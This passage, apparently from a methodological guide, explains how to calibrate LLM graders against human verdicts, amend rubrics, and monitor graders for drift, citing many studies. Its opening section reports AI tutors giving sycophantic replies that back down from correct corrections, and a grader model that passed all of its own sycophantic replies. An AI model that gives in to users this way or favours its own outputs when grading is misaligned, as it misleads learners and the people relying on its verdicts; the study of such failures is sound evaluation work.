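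The same two models also graded 4,529 of the tutors' replies by a shared rubric and disagreed on 530. The researchers re-judged all 530 and decided that 520 were sycophantic and 10 were sound. They also re-judged 100 randomly chosen replies on which the graders had agreed. Both graders had passed all 98 of the usable replies in this sample, but the researchers judged 10 to be sycophantic.

Disagreement between the graders was therefore a very good sign of a problem, but their agreement did not reliably mean that a reply was sound. The published figures imply that both graders passed about 3,890 replies. If a tenth of those were sycophantic, both graders missed about 400 sycophantic replies. The study puts the tutors' overall rate of sycophancy at 14.1 per cent, which includes the 10 cases found in the audit but not the further cases that the audit suggests were missed. Including them would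 raise the rate to about 23 per cent, or somewhere between 19 and 29 per cent given the sample size.

In most of the disagreements, Claude flagged a reply as sycophantic and GPT-5.2 did not. Claude flagged 634 replies and GPT-5.2 flagged 120. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that the graders had different thresholds for when warmth and hedging amount to backing down from a correction. A reply that corrects a student gently can look much like one that politely gives in. Such disagreements suggest either that a rubric needs to define this boundary more clearly or that the graders' judgements really differ.

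GPT-5.2 also flagged none of its own replies, although 322 of them were sycophantic. The published rates imply that Claude gave about 317 sycophantic replies, including those that both graders flagged, and GPT-5.2 caught about 117 of them, or 37 per cent. This gap makes favouritism more plausible than the disputed cases alone suggest. Kasneci and Kasneci doubt that favouritism is the main reason because GPT-5.2 also missed 200 of 210 sycophantic replies by Claude. But those 210 came almost entirely from the disputed replies, where one of the two graders had usually missed the problem, so they understate how well GPT-5.2 graded Claude. Claude's failures may also have been easier to spot, since it gave in most often to misplaced jargon, while GPT-5.2 gave in most often to appeals to authority or feelings.

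## How does a disagreement become an amendment to the rubric?

Of the 24 disagreements in the pilot, 15 came from the rubric (eight from a rule that could be read two ways, seven from a case the rubric didn't cover) and nine were slips. Better wording would not have prevented the slips, and the grader can misapply any rule the team adds, so the team should amend the rubric only for the other 15.

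### Which disagreements call for a change

| Cause | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Slip by the grader | Leaves the rubric alone, and tries a better model if slips are common |
| Slip by the reviewer | Corrects the reference verdict and keeps the original in the log |
| Two readings of a rule | Chooses one reading and writes it into the rubric |
| Case the rubric doesn't cover | Gets a decision from whoever sets the standard, then writes it in |
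| Different information | Gives both the same material |
| Defensible difference of judgement | Marks the reply as contested |

Content analysts also have to decide whether a model has misunderstood the categories in their codebook or the categories themselves need revision (*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, 2026). *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a five-step audit for making this decision. Researchers find the categories with poor results, locate the errors, attribute them to a cause, revise the faulty entries one at a time, and test each version on held-out data. They change the codebook only to fix its recurring defects, and only record model errors and doubtful reference labels. They keep the model and its settings the same, so any change in the results must come from the codebook.

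The audit also sets aside judgements that the codebook never specified, including those on the seven common-knowledge replies. The rubric doesn't settle whether obvious advice needs a source, so someone has to decide what the chatbot should do. A clinician who sets the standard can make that decision, but a team that borrowed its rubric from a regulator should log the question and ask the regulator.

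*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to keep revising the instructions until clarifying them no longer resolves disagreements. To find more unclear rules, it recommends reading texts on which several models disagree rather than more randomly chosen texts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also directs experts' time to texts on which models disagree. Weak models are a poor guide to unclear rules, because a model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other may simply be bad at following instructions.

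### Five kinds of amendment

- *Define a term.* The medical rubric requires a source to "support" a claim. The team could add that a study in mice doesn't support a claim about patients.
- *Split a double question.* "Is the dose correct and suitable for the patient's age?" becomes two questions. Old and new total scores are then no longer comparable, because the number of questions has changed.
- *State an exception.* Common knowledge needs no source. An exception needs clear limits, or the grader may apply it too widely.
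- *Add an example near the boundary.* A reply with no sources at all teaches the grader little. Two nearly identical replies with different verdicts are more useful. The team should also balance passes and fails, since mostly positive examples made the grader tested by Ahmad and colleagues much too lenient.
- *Remove a criterion.* This makes sense if nobody uses the results or if careful readers can't apply it consistently. It also removes every disagreement about that criterion, so higher agreement afterwards doesn't show that the rest of the rubric has improved.

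### Two amendments to the medical rubric

The rubric's original rule was "A cited source must support each medical claim." If the clinician who sets the standard agrees with the reviewer on both open questions, the log will contain these two entries.

| | Amendment 1 | Amendment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and version | 3 March, version 2 | 3 March, version 2 |
| New wording | "Fail the reply if any medical claim lacks support from a cited source, even if all the others have it." | "A claim needs no source if most adults already know it and it contains no dose, figure or drug name." |
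| Cause | Two readings | Omitted case |
| Cases that prompted it | 8 replies that the grader passed and the reviewer failed | 7 replies that the grader failed and the reviewer passed |
| Clinician's reason | A patient may act on the one unsupported claim | Requiring sources for obvious advice would fail good replies |
| Human verdicts to judge again | The reviewer's 160 passes | The reviewer's 40 fails and the second doctor's 29 |

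The second amendment also needs a pair of examples near the boundary. "People with a fever should drink three litres of water a day" needs a source because it contains a figure, while "People with a fever should drink enough water" does not.

The team should adopt the two amendments together. Many good replies cite sources for their main claims and end with a line of obvious advice. With only the first amendment, a grader that applied the rule literally would fail all of these replies, and false alarms could rise well above 12.

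The last row of the table depends on whether each amendment makes the rule stricter or more lenient. The first makes it stricter, which can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse, so the reviewer has to check the 160 passes for claims that he or she let through. The second makes it more lenient, so only fails can change. The reviewer can settle most of those from the logged reasons. For instance, if the reviewer failed a reply because its dose wasn't in the cited article, the fail stands.

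Rereading 160 passes takes longer. To save time, the team could have the grader list the unsourced claims in each reply. The reviewer would then read every reply with at least one listed claim and a random sample of the others. The reviewer shouldn't see the lists or know which group a reply came from.

The second doctor's verdicts need to be reviewed because the seven common-knowledge replies that this doctor failed become passes under the new wording. The original grader is then right on only 3 of the 24 disputed replies instead of 10, so a fair comparison of the old and new graders has to use the same reference verdicts for both.

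The grader has to judge all 200 replies again, because changing its prompt can affect verdicts unrelated to the amendment. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends rerunning the annotation and recalculating agreement after every round of changes. When a correction to a label is uncertain, it advises keeping both the original and the revised label, with the reason for the change.

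### The revision of the GRoLTS checklist

Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, used disagreements between humans and LLMs to revise GRoLTS, a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions about how fully a paper reports a latent trajectory study. In these studies, researchers follow people over time and use statistics to sort them into groups, such as people whose trauma symptoms fade and people whose symptoms last. They usually try several solutions with different numbers of groups before choosing one.

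Five language models answered the 21 questions for 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder. Experts had already rated these papers for a study published in 2017. For each question, the software selected the paper's ten most relevant passages, each about 1,000 words long. The model then answered yes or no, with a short reason and quotations.

The models' average agreement with the experts ranged from nearly 100 per cent on some questions to about 10 per cent on question 18. Random answers would match about half the time, so 10 per cent means the models consistently interpreted question 18 differently from the experts. The question was whether the paper included plots for each solution the researchers had tried. The models often answered yes if they found one plot, while the experts required a plot for every solution.

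The models accepted partial reporting elsewhere too. When asked whether a paper gave the group sizes for every solution, they often answered yes after finding the sizes for only one or a few. On a question about the distribution of the variables, the models accepted basic descriptive statistics, but the experts wanted evidence that the researchers had tested the distribution.

Van der Kuil and colleagues used these patterns to draft changes, discussed them with eight experts, and arrived at 19 questions.

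| Change | Old checklist | New checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Group sizes for every solution | One question about the final solution and one about all solutions |
| Split | Number of solutions tried, including one with a single group | One question about the number and one about the single-group solution |
| Definition | Information about the distribution of the variables | The same, with examples such as tests for normality |
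| Condition dropped | If the goal is to classify people, does the paper report entropy (a measure of how clearly the groups separate)? | Does the paper report entropy? |
| Removal | Plots for every solution, and three other questions | None |

The models then answered the new questions for the same papers. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts and the correlation between its ranking of the papers by total score and theirs.

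| Model | Cohen's kappa, old | Cohen's kappa, new | Rank correlation, old | Rank correlation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Fleiss' kappa for the five models and the human ratings together rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Only five of the 15 pairs among these six raters include the human ratings, so this figure mostly reflects how well the models agreed with each other. The Cohen's kappas are more relevant, and all five rose.

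GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more on individual questions but ranked the papers less well. With only 38 papers, chance could explain much of the drop in ranking accuracy. Still, a team that compares papers by total score can't assume that higher agreement on individual questions will improve the ranking.

Some of the rise in kappa probably came from removing four questions, including the one with the lowest agreement, rather than from clearer wording. If agreement were 80 per cent on 17 questions and 30 per cent on the other four, the average would be about 70 per cent, and removing the four would raise it to 80 without any change to the rest. A drawback of the removal is that the new checklist no longer records whether a paper shows plots for every solution.

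Rewording the questions also creates a problem with the human labels, because the experts had answered the old versions. Van der Kuil and colleagues mapped those answers onto the new questions. An old "yes" to a double question can be mapped because both halves must be true, but an old "no" doesn't show which half was missing. The question about entropy has a similar problem, because the experts answered it with a condition that the new version lacks. It was one of three questions on which the trauma papers' results differed from those for other topics, and all three had new wording. Van der Kuil and colleagues suggest that the mapping may have caused the differences, or that the human raters understood the questions differently.

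They also tested the new checklist on 32 papers about educational achievement and 37 about adolescent delinquency. Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 and 0.61, so the new questions worked about as well on other topics. But the models didn't answer the old questions for those papers, so we can't tell whether the new ones were an improvement there.

Splitting a question also may not make models check for completeness. The old checklist already had separate questions about plots for the final solution and plots for every solution, and the second was the notorious question 18. The medical rubric similarly requires support for every claim. The team may need to tell the grader to list the claims and check each one, and also to state that a single unsupported claim fails the reply.

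### Criteria drift

The reviewer's own standard can also change during the pilot, so a disagreement does not always mean that the rubric failed to express what the reviewer wanted. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to mark a language model's outputs as good or bad and to build automatic checks from those marks. The suggested task for the model was to extract named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

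The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of them only while grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also twice graded an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to be consistent with earlier grades.

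Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. They doubt more time would have helped, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare the practitioners to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes and then regrade the earlier work.

Changing "all" to "most" corrected an overly strict rule if an occasional common noun does no harm to whoever uses the list. If it does cause harm, the practitioners lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The study had no outside standard for determining which had happened.

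*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for three prompts in their field. They then read three outputs for each prompt and revised their criteria. Five language models did the same.

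After seeing the outputs, experts, lay users and models changed their criteria, which became more alike because all three now based them on features of the outputs. Experts had often applied their specialist knowledge earlier, when they had seen only the prompt. One dietitian, for example, set limits for the sugar, fibre and protein in a recommended cereal. After seeing the outputs, experts also added criteria in response to errors, and lay users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that teams that leave the job to models alone may fit their criteria to flawed outputs.

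These findings suggest that the clinician should write a first version of the rubric before reading any replies and keep it for comparison. Later changes should have a reason that would make sense to a colleague who hasn't seen the replies, such as "A patient may act on the one unsupported claim." "Most of the replies do this" would not make sense to that colleague as a reason, and a rule justified that way may fail as soon as the chatbot changes.

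Standards can also shift gradually without anyone proposing a new rule. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly. The average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month, but it fell to 0.19 after the researchers subtracted the change on other unchanged pairs in the same months. Most of the models' apparent decline was therefore common to all the evaluations.

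*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) estimated the shift in human standards from control ideas that people rated again in a later round. To check for a similar shift in a pilot, the medical team could mix 20 early replies into the last batch, with their original verdicts hidden. If the reviewer now fails five replies that passed earlier and passes none that failed, the reviewer's standard has probably become stricter, and the early passes need another look. If verdicts change in both directions, carelessness or difficult replies are a more likely explanation.

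### Should the rubric or the reviewer give way?

Even with a stable standard, a reviewer may disagree with the rubric. The team can then change the rubric to match the reviewer, or keep the rubric and change the verdict.

*SCICONVBENCH*, the benchmark of scientific conversations, handled this with a third set of verdicts. Before the main annotation, its expert scored five practice cases, and the researchers compared those scores with reference scores that the benchmark's authors had agreed on. Where the two differed, the researchers kept the reference scores and rewrote the rubric. They clarified how to calculate the share of planted problems that a model had asked about, and when to give half a point to a result that only partly preserved the user's task. The authors' intended standard therefore took priority over both the expert's reading and the rubric's original wording.

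This approach is sensible if the rubric's writers know what they want and have only expressed it badly. It doesn't guard against wrong reference scores, and five cases can reveal only a few of a rubric's problems. The expert later flagged another five of the 80 main cases as ambiguous under the rubric, and the researchers kept them with the expert's best-effort scores.

In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate what experienced surgeons said to trainees during operations. It scored six criteria, such as clarity and urgency, from 1 to 5. Two people with surgical knowledge rated 30 practice examples without seeing the model's scores. If they differed by two points or more, they discussed the example and agreed on a score. The researchers added an example to the rubric only if both people had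 independently given it the same score and GPT-4o had given a different one. They added at most two new examples to each score description.

This rule keeps one person's habits out of the rubric. On 30 new examples, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the human raters ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for whether the trainee could act on the advice. Those figures are for the finished rubric, so they don't show how much the added examples helped.

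In the medical pilot, the rule would affect the two amendments differently. The reviewer and the second doctor both failed the eight partly sourced replies without seeing each other's verdicts, so those replies could serve as examples for the first amendment. The grader's six slips would also qualify, but an example of a misread table probably wouldn't teach the grader much about other tables. The seven common-knowledge replies wouldn't qualify, because the second doctor agreed with the grader.

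More votes would not settle that question, since both doctors applied a defensible standard. The clinician has to choose. If the clinician had sided with the second doctor, the rubric would require a source even for obvious advice, and the reviewer would have to accept that decision. The seven replies would become fails, and the reviewer would have to search the other 153 passes for obvious advice without a source.

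## How can one tell whether an amendment improved the grader?

The team reruns the grader on the 200 pilot replies with both amendments in place. If it now matches the reviewer on the 15 replies that prompted the amendments and nothing else changes, agreement rises from 88 to 95.5 per cent. But the team wrote the amendments to change those 15 verdicts, so the rise is only weak evidence that the grader will agree with the reviewer more often on new replies.

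### Why the pilot's replies flatter a new rubric

Some of the improvement could appear even without an amendment, because a grader doesn't always give the same reply the same verdict. Suppose 10 replies are so borderline that the grader gets each one wrong 60 per cent of the time. One run produces about six errors. If the team reruns the unchanged grader on all 10, it will get two or three of those six right. About as many of the other four will go from right to wrong, but a team that checks only its list of errors won't see them.

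Rerunning the grader on all 200 replies removes that effect, but the new wording may still fit only the pilot. A rule about one drug in pregnancy might correct three logged replies and hardly ever apply in the full run. The team needs held-out replies to check for this problem.

Held-out replies also become a less reliable test with reuse. If the team tests a wording on them, gets a poor result, changes the wording and tests again, the held-out verdicts have influenced the rubric, even if nobody read the replies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that such reuse can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out set. For example, a team might try ten wordings that are each right 88 per cent of the time and keep the one that scores best on 100 held-out replies. If the wordings made independent errors, the winner would score about 93 per cent on average.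 Real wordings share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but the winner's score still tends to be too high.

A standard formula shows how expensive it is to avoid this. To keep the measured accuracy of *T* versions within ε of the truth, with probability 1 − δ, a team needs at least

ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

replies. For five versions, a margin of 10 points and a probability of 95 per cent, that is 265. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that the formula no longer gives this guarantee when each version depends on the previous result. Drawing a new set for every version restores the guarantee, but the team then needs five sets of 265, or 1,325 replies. The formula allows for the worst case, so a team can often manage with fewer.

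*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* also presents an algorithm for reusing a held-out set safely. With a few hundred replies, it is simpler to divide them into three sets: one for writing amendments, one for choosing between wordings, and one for a single final test.

### A test on 100 fresh replies

Suppose the reviewer judges 100 fresh replies blind under the amended rubric. The team then runs the grader on them twice, once with the old rubric and once with the amended one, and counts a verdict as right if it matches the reviewer's.

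| | New rubric right | New rubric wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rubric right | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Old rubric wrong | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The new rubric produced 9 errors, down from 12 with the old one. It corrected five wrong verdicts and made two correct ones wrong. *McNemar's test* uses only these seven replies, because the other 93 received the same verdict under both rubrics and so can't show which is better.

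If the rubrics were equally good, each of the seven changes would be as likely to be a correction as a new error. The seven could then come out in 128 equally likely ways, 29 of which have at least five corrections (21 with five, 7 with six and 1 with seven). The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, is therefore 2 × 29/128, or nearly half (*p* ≈ 0.45), so the team hasn't shown that the new rubric is better.

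It hasn't ruled out an improvement either. The estimated gain is 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 8 points better. If the same proportions held in 400 replies, with 20 corrections and 8 new errors, *p* would be about 0.04. With 100 replies, six corrections and no new errors would also bring *p* below 0.05 (*p* = 0.03).

The team may still keep the amendment because it states what the clinician wants, but they can't claim that the grader has become more accurate.

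A team that tests many amendments will eventually find one that seems to work by chance. If five amendments are useless and each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one seems to work is about 23 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

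A new rubric can also catch more failures just by making the grader stricter. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) checked for this at Meta in *AutoRefine*. They had a model rewrite a grader's prompt using 127 code changes written by an AI agent, used another 85 to choose the best version, and tested that version on a final 85. Thirteen of the final 85 had failed software tests hidden from the grader.

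| Prompt | Failures caught | Good changes passed | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, default threshold | 50% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Original, threshold tuned on the first set | 69% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Rewritten | 64% | 95% | 0.60 |

Tuning the threshold made the original grader catch more failures but also reject many more good changes. The rewritten prompt improved on both. McNemar's test comparing the rewritten prompt with the tuned original gave a *p* of 0.013 or less in each of three repetitions, so stricter grading doesn't explain the gain.

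### Edits that raised or lowered agreement with people

No kind of rubric edit can be assumed to improve the grader. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several kinds with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders. The two tasks were scoring school essays and checking whether a response followed its instructions. The human scores came from existing datasets, so only the models received the edited rubrics.

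The researchers compared asking about all the criteria in one request, asking about each criterion separately, and asking separately with three scored examples and extra context. These are some of the results, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation:

| Task and grader | All in one request | Separate requests | Separate, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay, word choice: GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
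| Persuasive essay, word choice: Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Essay about a set text, content: GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| Essay about a set text, content: Llama | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Following instructions: GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions: Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Grading each criterion in a separate request helped most with instruction following. When the graders answered all the yes-or-no questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". On essays, separating the criteria usually helped, but it lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the content of one type of essay.

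Adding examples and context to separate requests raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay criterion. The same additions significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three of the five criteria for persuasive essays. A team that switched from GPT-4o to Llama and kept the amended prompt could therefore lose accuracy because of an edit that had helped GPT-4o. The researchers added the examples and context together, so the results don't show which made the difference.

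More examples didn't always improve agreement. For GPT-4o's overall essay scores, using three examples instead of the original 10 to 18 lowered agreement on two essay tasks (from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687) and raised it on a third (from 0.629 to 0.644). The examples for the first two tasks included explanations of their scores, and Huynh and colleagues suggest these explanations may matter more than the scores alone.

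Breaking one overall judgement into several criteria didn't reliably help either. The researchers point to complicated criteria and to how they combined the scores. For instance, using the share of "yes" answers as the score gives every instruction equal weight, while a person might care about some much more than others.

The choice of test items can have a larger effect than any of these edits. GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 on responses that all three experts had given the same overall score for following instructions, but 0.220 on responses that all three had scored differently. A team that tests its old rubric on one set of responses and its new one on another may only be measuring which set is easier.

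### Amendments written without human verdicts

Letting graders find and repair unclear rules themselves could reduce the need for human verdicts, which are expensive. *Agreement Without Alignment*, by Han and Kim, carefully tests this idea. Its five graders, three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google, scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue.

The procedure had four steps:

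1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for summaries and dialogue into separate clauses. The medical rubric already consisted of 34 criteria, which brought the total to 75.
2. The five graders applied every clause to a development set, a fifth of the data. For each clause, Han and Kim counted how often pairs of graders gave different verdicts.
3. They selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and no more than half of those for any one quality.
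4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the disputed items and the graders' reasons. It added examples if there were items that all five graders had passed and others that all five had failed.

Adding examples might raise agreement no matter which clauses receive them. Han and Kim therefore created a control rubric. The same editor rewrote 23 clauses in each version, but those in the control were chosen at random from the clauses Han and Kim hadn't selected. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, used human labels only to measure the results, and sent the graders 129,770 requests.

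The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% confidence intervals. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among graders. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for summaries, F1 for medical conversations and Spearman's correlation for dialogue.

| Comparison | News summaries | Medical conversations | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among graders, against the original rubric | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
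| Agreement among graders, against the random edits | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, against the original rubric | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, selecting the disputed clauses clearly mattered, because the random edits produced almost none of the rise in agreement among graders. However, the gain didn't detectably carry over to the experts. Neither of the other two datasets showed a rise of at least 0.05, the minimum Han and Kim had set. The fall of 0.023 on medical conversations was not significant after Holm's correction for nine tests (*p* = 0.155).

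Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. All three intervals include zero, so the differences may be due to chance. But they don't support the idea that fixing the most disputed clauses makes graders agree more with people.

The medical result is a limited test, because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15 per cent of the items. The editor also came from the same model family as three of the graders and rewrote each clause only once. More rounds or a different editor might do better.

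Han and Kim attribute the result on summaries to information the editor model lacked. Disagreement among graders shows that a clause has several readings, but not which one the human annotators intended. In the medical pilot, five graders might disagree about whether "people with a fever should drink enough water" needs a source. An editor model could end the disagreement by requiring a source for every claim. All five graders would then fail the seven common-knowledge replies, agreeing with each other but not with the clinician.

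### Why graders can converge away from people

Graders may also share preferences that people don't have. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five graders with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. It measured the average correlation between two people, between two graders, and between a grader and a person.

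| What they rated | Two people | Two graders | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Fulfilment of the task | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two, the graders agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. The gap was smaller on the third, where a rater can verify the answers.

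Adding more graders didn't close the gap with people on language. The researchers left out one person at a time and used the average score of the other two as the reference. They expressed each correlation with the reference as an angle whose cosine is the correlation, so 0 degrees means perfect correlation and 90 degrees means none. One grader was on average 75.4 degrees from the reference, and the average of five graders was 67.6 degrees away. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar graders gives about 66.5 degrees, still farther away than the person left out, at 64.4. On task fulfilment, two graders were enough to get closer to the reference than that person.

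Averaging graders' scores cancels their independent errors but keeps the ones they share. Mukherjee and colleagues can't tell whether the graders fail to detect what people care about or detect it but give it less weight than people do. Either way, rewriting a rubric clause until graders agree could strengthen a shared error.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with a method that uses no human labels. The method drops criteria on which graders disagree instead of rewriting them, and agreement with human verdicts on one benchmark rose from 0.604 to 0.743. But the remaining criteria cover less, and average agreement can rise even if graders apply them no better than before, as with the questions dropped from the GRoLTS checklist. The graders also still gave positive verdicts more often than people did, 56 to 63 per cent of the time compared with 47 per cent.

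A sensible division of work is to use disagreement among graders to find unclear clauses, have the clinician decide what those clauses mean, and test the new wording against human verdicts on fresh replies.

### When to stop amending

The team should set its stopping rule before it starts. Shahidi and colleagues stopped when agreement reached a target, when no disagreements remained, or after five rounds.

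It also helps to keep the best version of the rubric instead of the latest. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes graders at Netflix that check short explanations of why a member might like a title. Software rewrites the rubric repeatedly and keeps the version that scores best on a validation set. On one criterion, rewriting based only on wrong verdicts made the grader worse in every round, so the software kept more or less the original rubric. When it also used cases in which the grader had failed an explanation for the wrong reason, the rubric improved.

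Sometimes no wording can help because the grader lacks the information it needs. In another experiment, Shahidi and colleagues withheld the correct solution that the grader had used for comparison. A model that knew which code changes had failed their tests could not explain 12 of 13 failures from the material the grader would see. Two teams of engineers then reviewed 25 such failures without knowing the outcome. One team missed 23 and the other missed 22. A medical grader that receives only abstracts has the same problem.

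For the medical pilot, the team can stop revising the rubric once the grader meets the standard the clinicians set based on the consequences of its errors. It should also stop when only slips and contested replies remain. If the grader still misses too many failures at that point, the team needs a better model or more of the doctors' time.

### When to repeat the pilot

Agreement figures from a pilot apply only to the rubric, grader model and kind of item used in that pilot. If the team changes the rubric after the final test, it needs fresh replies to test the new version.

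A newer grader model also needs a new pilot. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive models from two families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, on the same items. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant gain under McNemar's exact test with Holm's correction, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons was significant even without the correction. Even a new model with the same accuracy as the old one may miss more failures and raise fewer false alarms, so the team has to measure its sensitivity again.

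Providers can also change a model without telling its users. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes regrading a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Because the items and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels must come from the grader. In tests with a real change of model version, the method correctly identified the grader as the source in all 60 runs.

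Checking such a set too often produces false alarms, because the 5 per cent risk on each test adds up. When Li ran an ordinary significance test after every new result, it raised an alarm in 75 per cent of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like betting. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each regraded item, bets that the gap has moved in a particular direction. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. With one criterion, a separate stake for each direction, and an alarm when either stake reaches 40, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however often the team looks.

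Fixed items can't show whether the grader still works on new kinds of reply. Shahidi and colleagues updated the prompt of a grader that checked an AI agent's attempts to make code run faster. Scott's pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 held-out code changes from the current version of the agent, but fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 from an older version. Both samples are tiny, but they show how an update can help on one kind of item and hurt on another. Similarly, BenGER's grader did worse on model-written exam answers than on human-written ones. The medical team should therefore repeat the pilot when a new version of the chatbot writes differently, or when the chatbot begins to answer questions about a new field such as children's medicine.

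### Review after release

After release, doctors will probably read the replies that the grader fails, because those need a decision. If they read only those, they can't see the grader becoming more lenient. For example, if a silent update reduced its sensitivity from 70 to 50 per cent and left its specificity unchanged, it would pass half of the bad replies instead of 30 per cent, and the doctors would read none of them.

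| Among 1,000 replies | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the grader catches | 28 | 20 |
| Good replies it wrongly fails | 72 | 72 |
| Share of its fails that doctors overturn | 72% | 78% |
| Failures among the replies it passes | 12 of 900 | 20 of 908 |

The doctors would notice only that they overturn slightly more of the grader's fails. As in the pilot's one-sided check, the grader would seem too strict when it is too lenient.

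The team therefore has to keep reviewing a random sample of passes, and because misses are rare, it has to do so for many weeks. In 300 random passes a week, a reviewer would expect to find about four failures before the update and between six and seven after it, a difference that chance could easily produce in a single week. Over ten weeks, the totals would be about 40 and 66, a difference that chance is much less likely to produce.

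Each week, Kong and colleagues sample about 300 explanations that the grader passed at once, passed after a revision, or rejected, including extra items about newer titles. At least three people rate each one, and the majority verdict is the reference. The system raises an alert if the grader scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

This limit depends on the raters' results. If three raters catch 92, 90 and 88 per cent of the failures, the grader must catch at least 86 per cent. If they catch 90, 80 and 70 per cent, it needs to catch only 60 per cent. A lower limit is fair when the week's items are difficult, but it also lets a poor grader pass when the raters were careless. For a medical chatbot, a fixed minimum based on the harm of a missed failure should apply as well. The grader stayed within the limit throughout Netflix's five-week trial, so the trial didn't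 test whether an alert would lead to a successful repair.

The weekly reviews also uncovered explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing or oddly phrased. The agreement scores did little to reveal these problems because the rubric had no rule against them. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines that the raters and the graders share.

Some teams watch the override rate instead. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a formal review if people override more than a set share of verdicts, such as 15 per cent. Doctors would override the medical grader on 72 per cent of its fails, 1.3 per cent of its passes and 8.4 per cent of a random sample of all the replies it graded, so whether it exceeds that limit depends on which replies they review. An override rate is useful only if the team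 also records how it chose the replies and whether the doctors saw the grader's verdict first.
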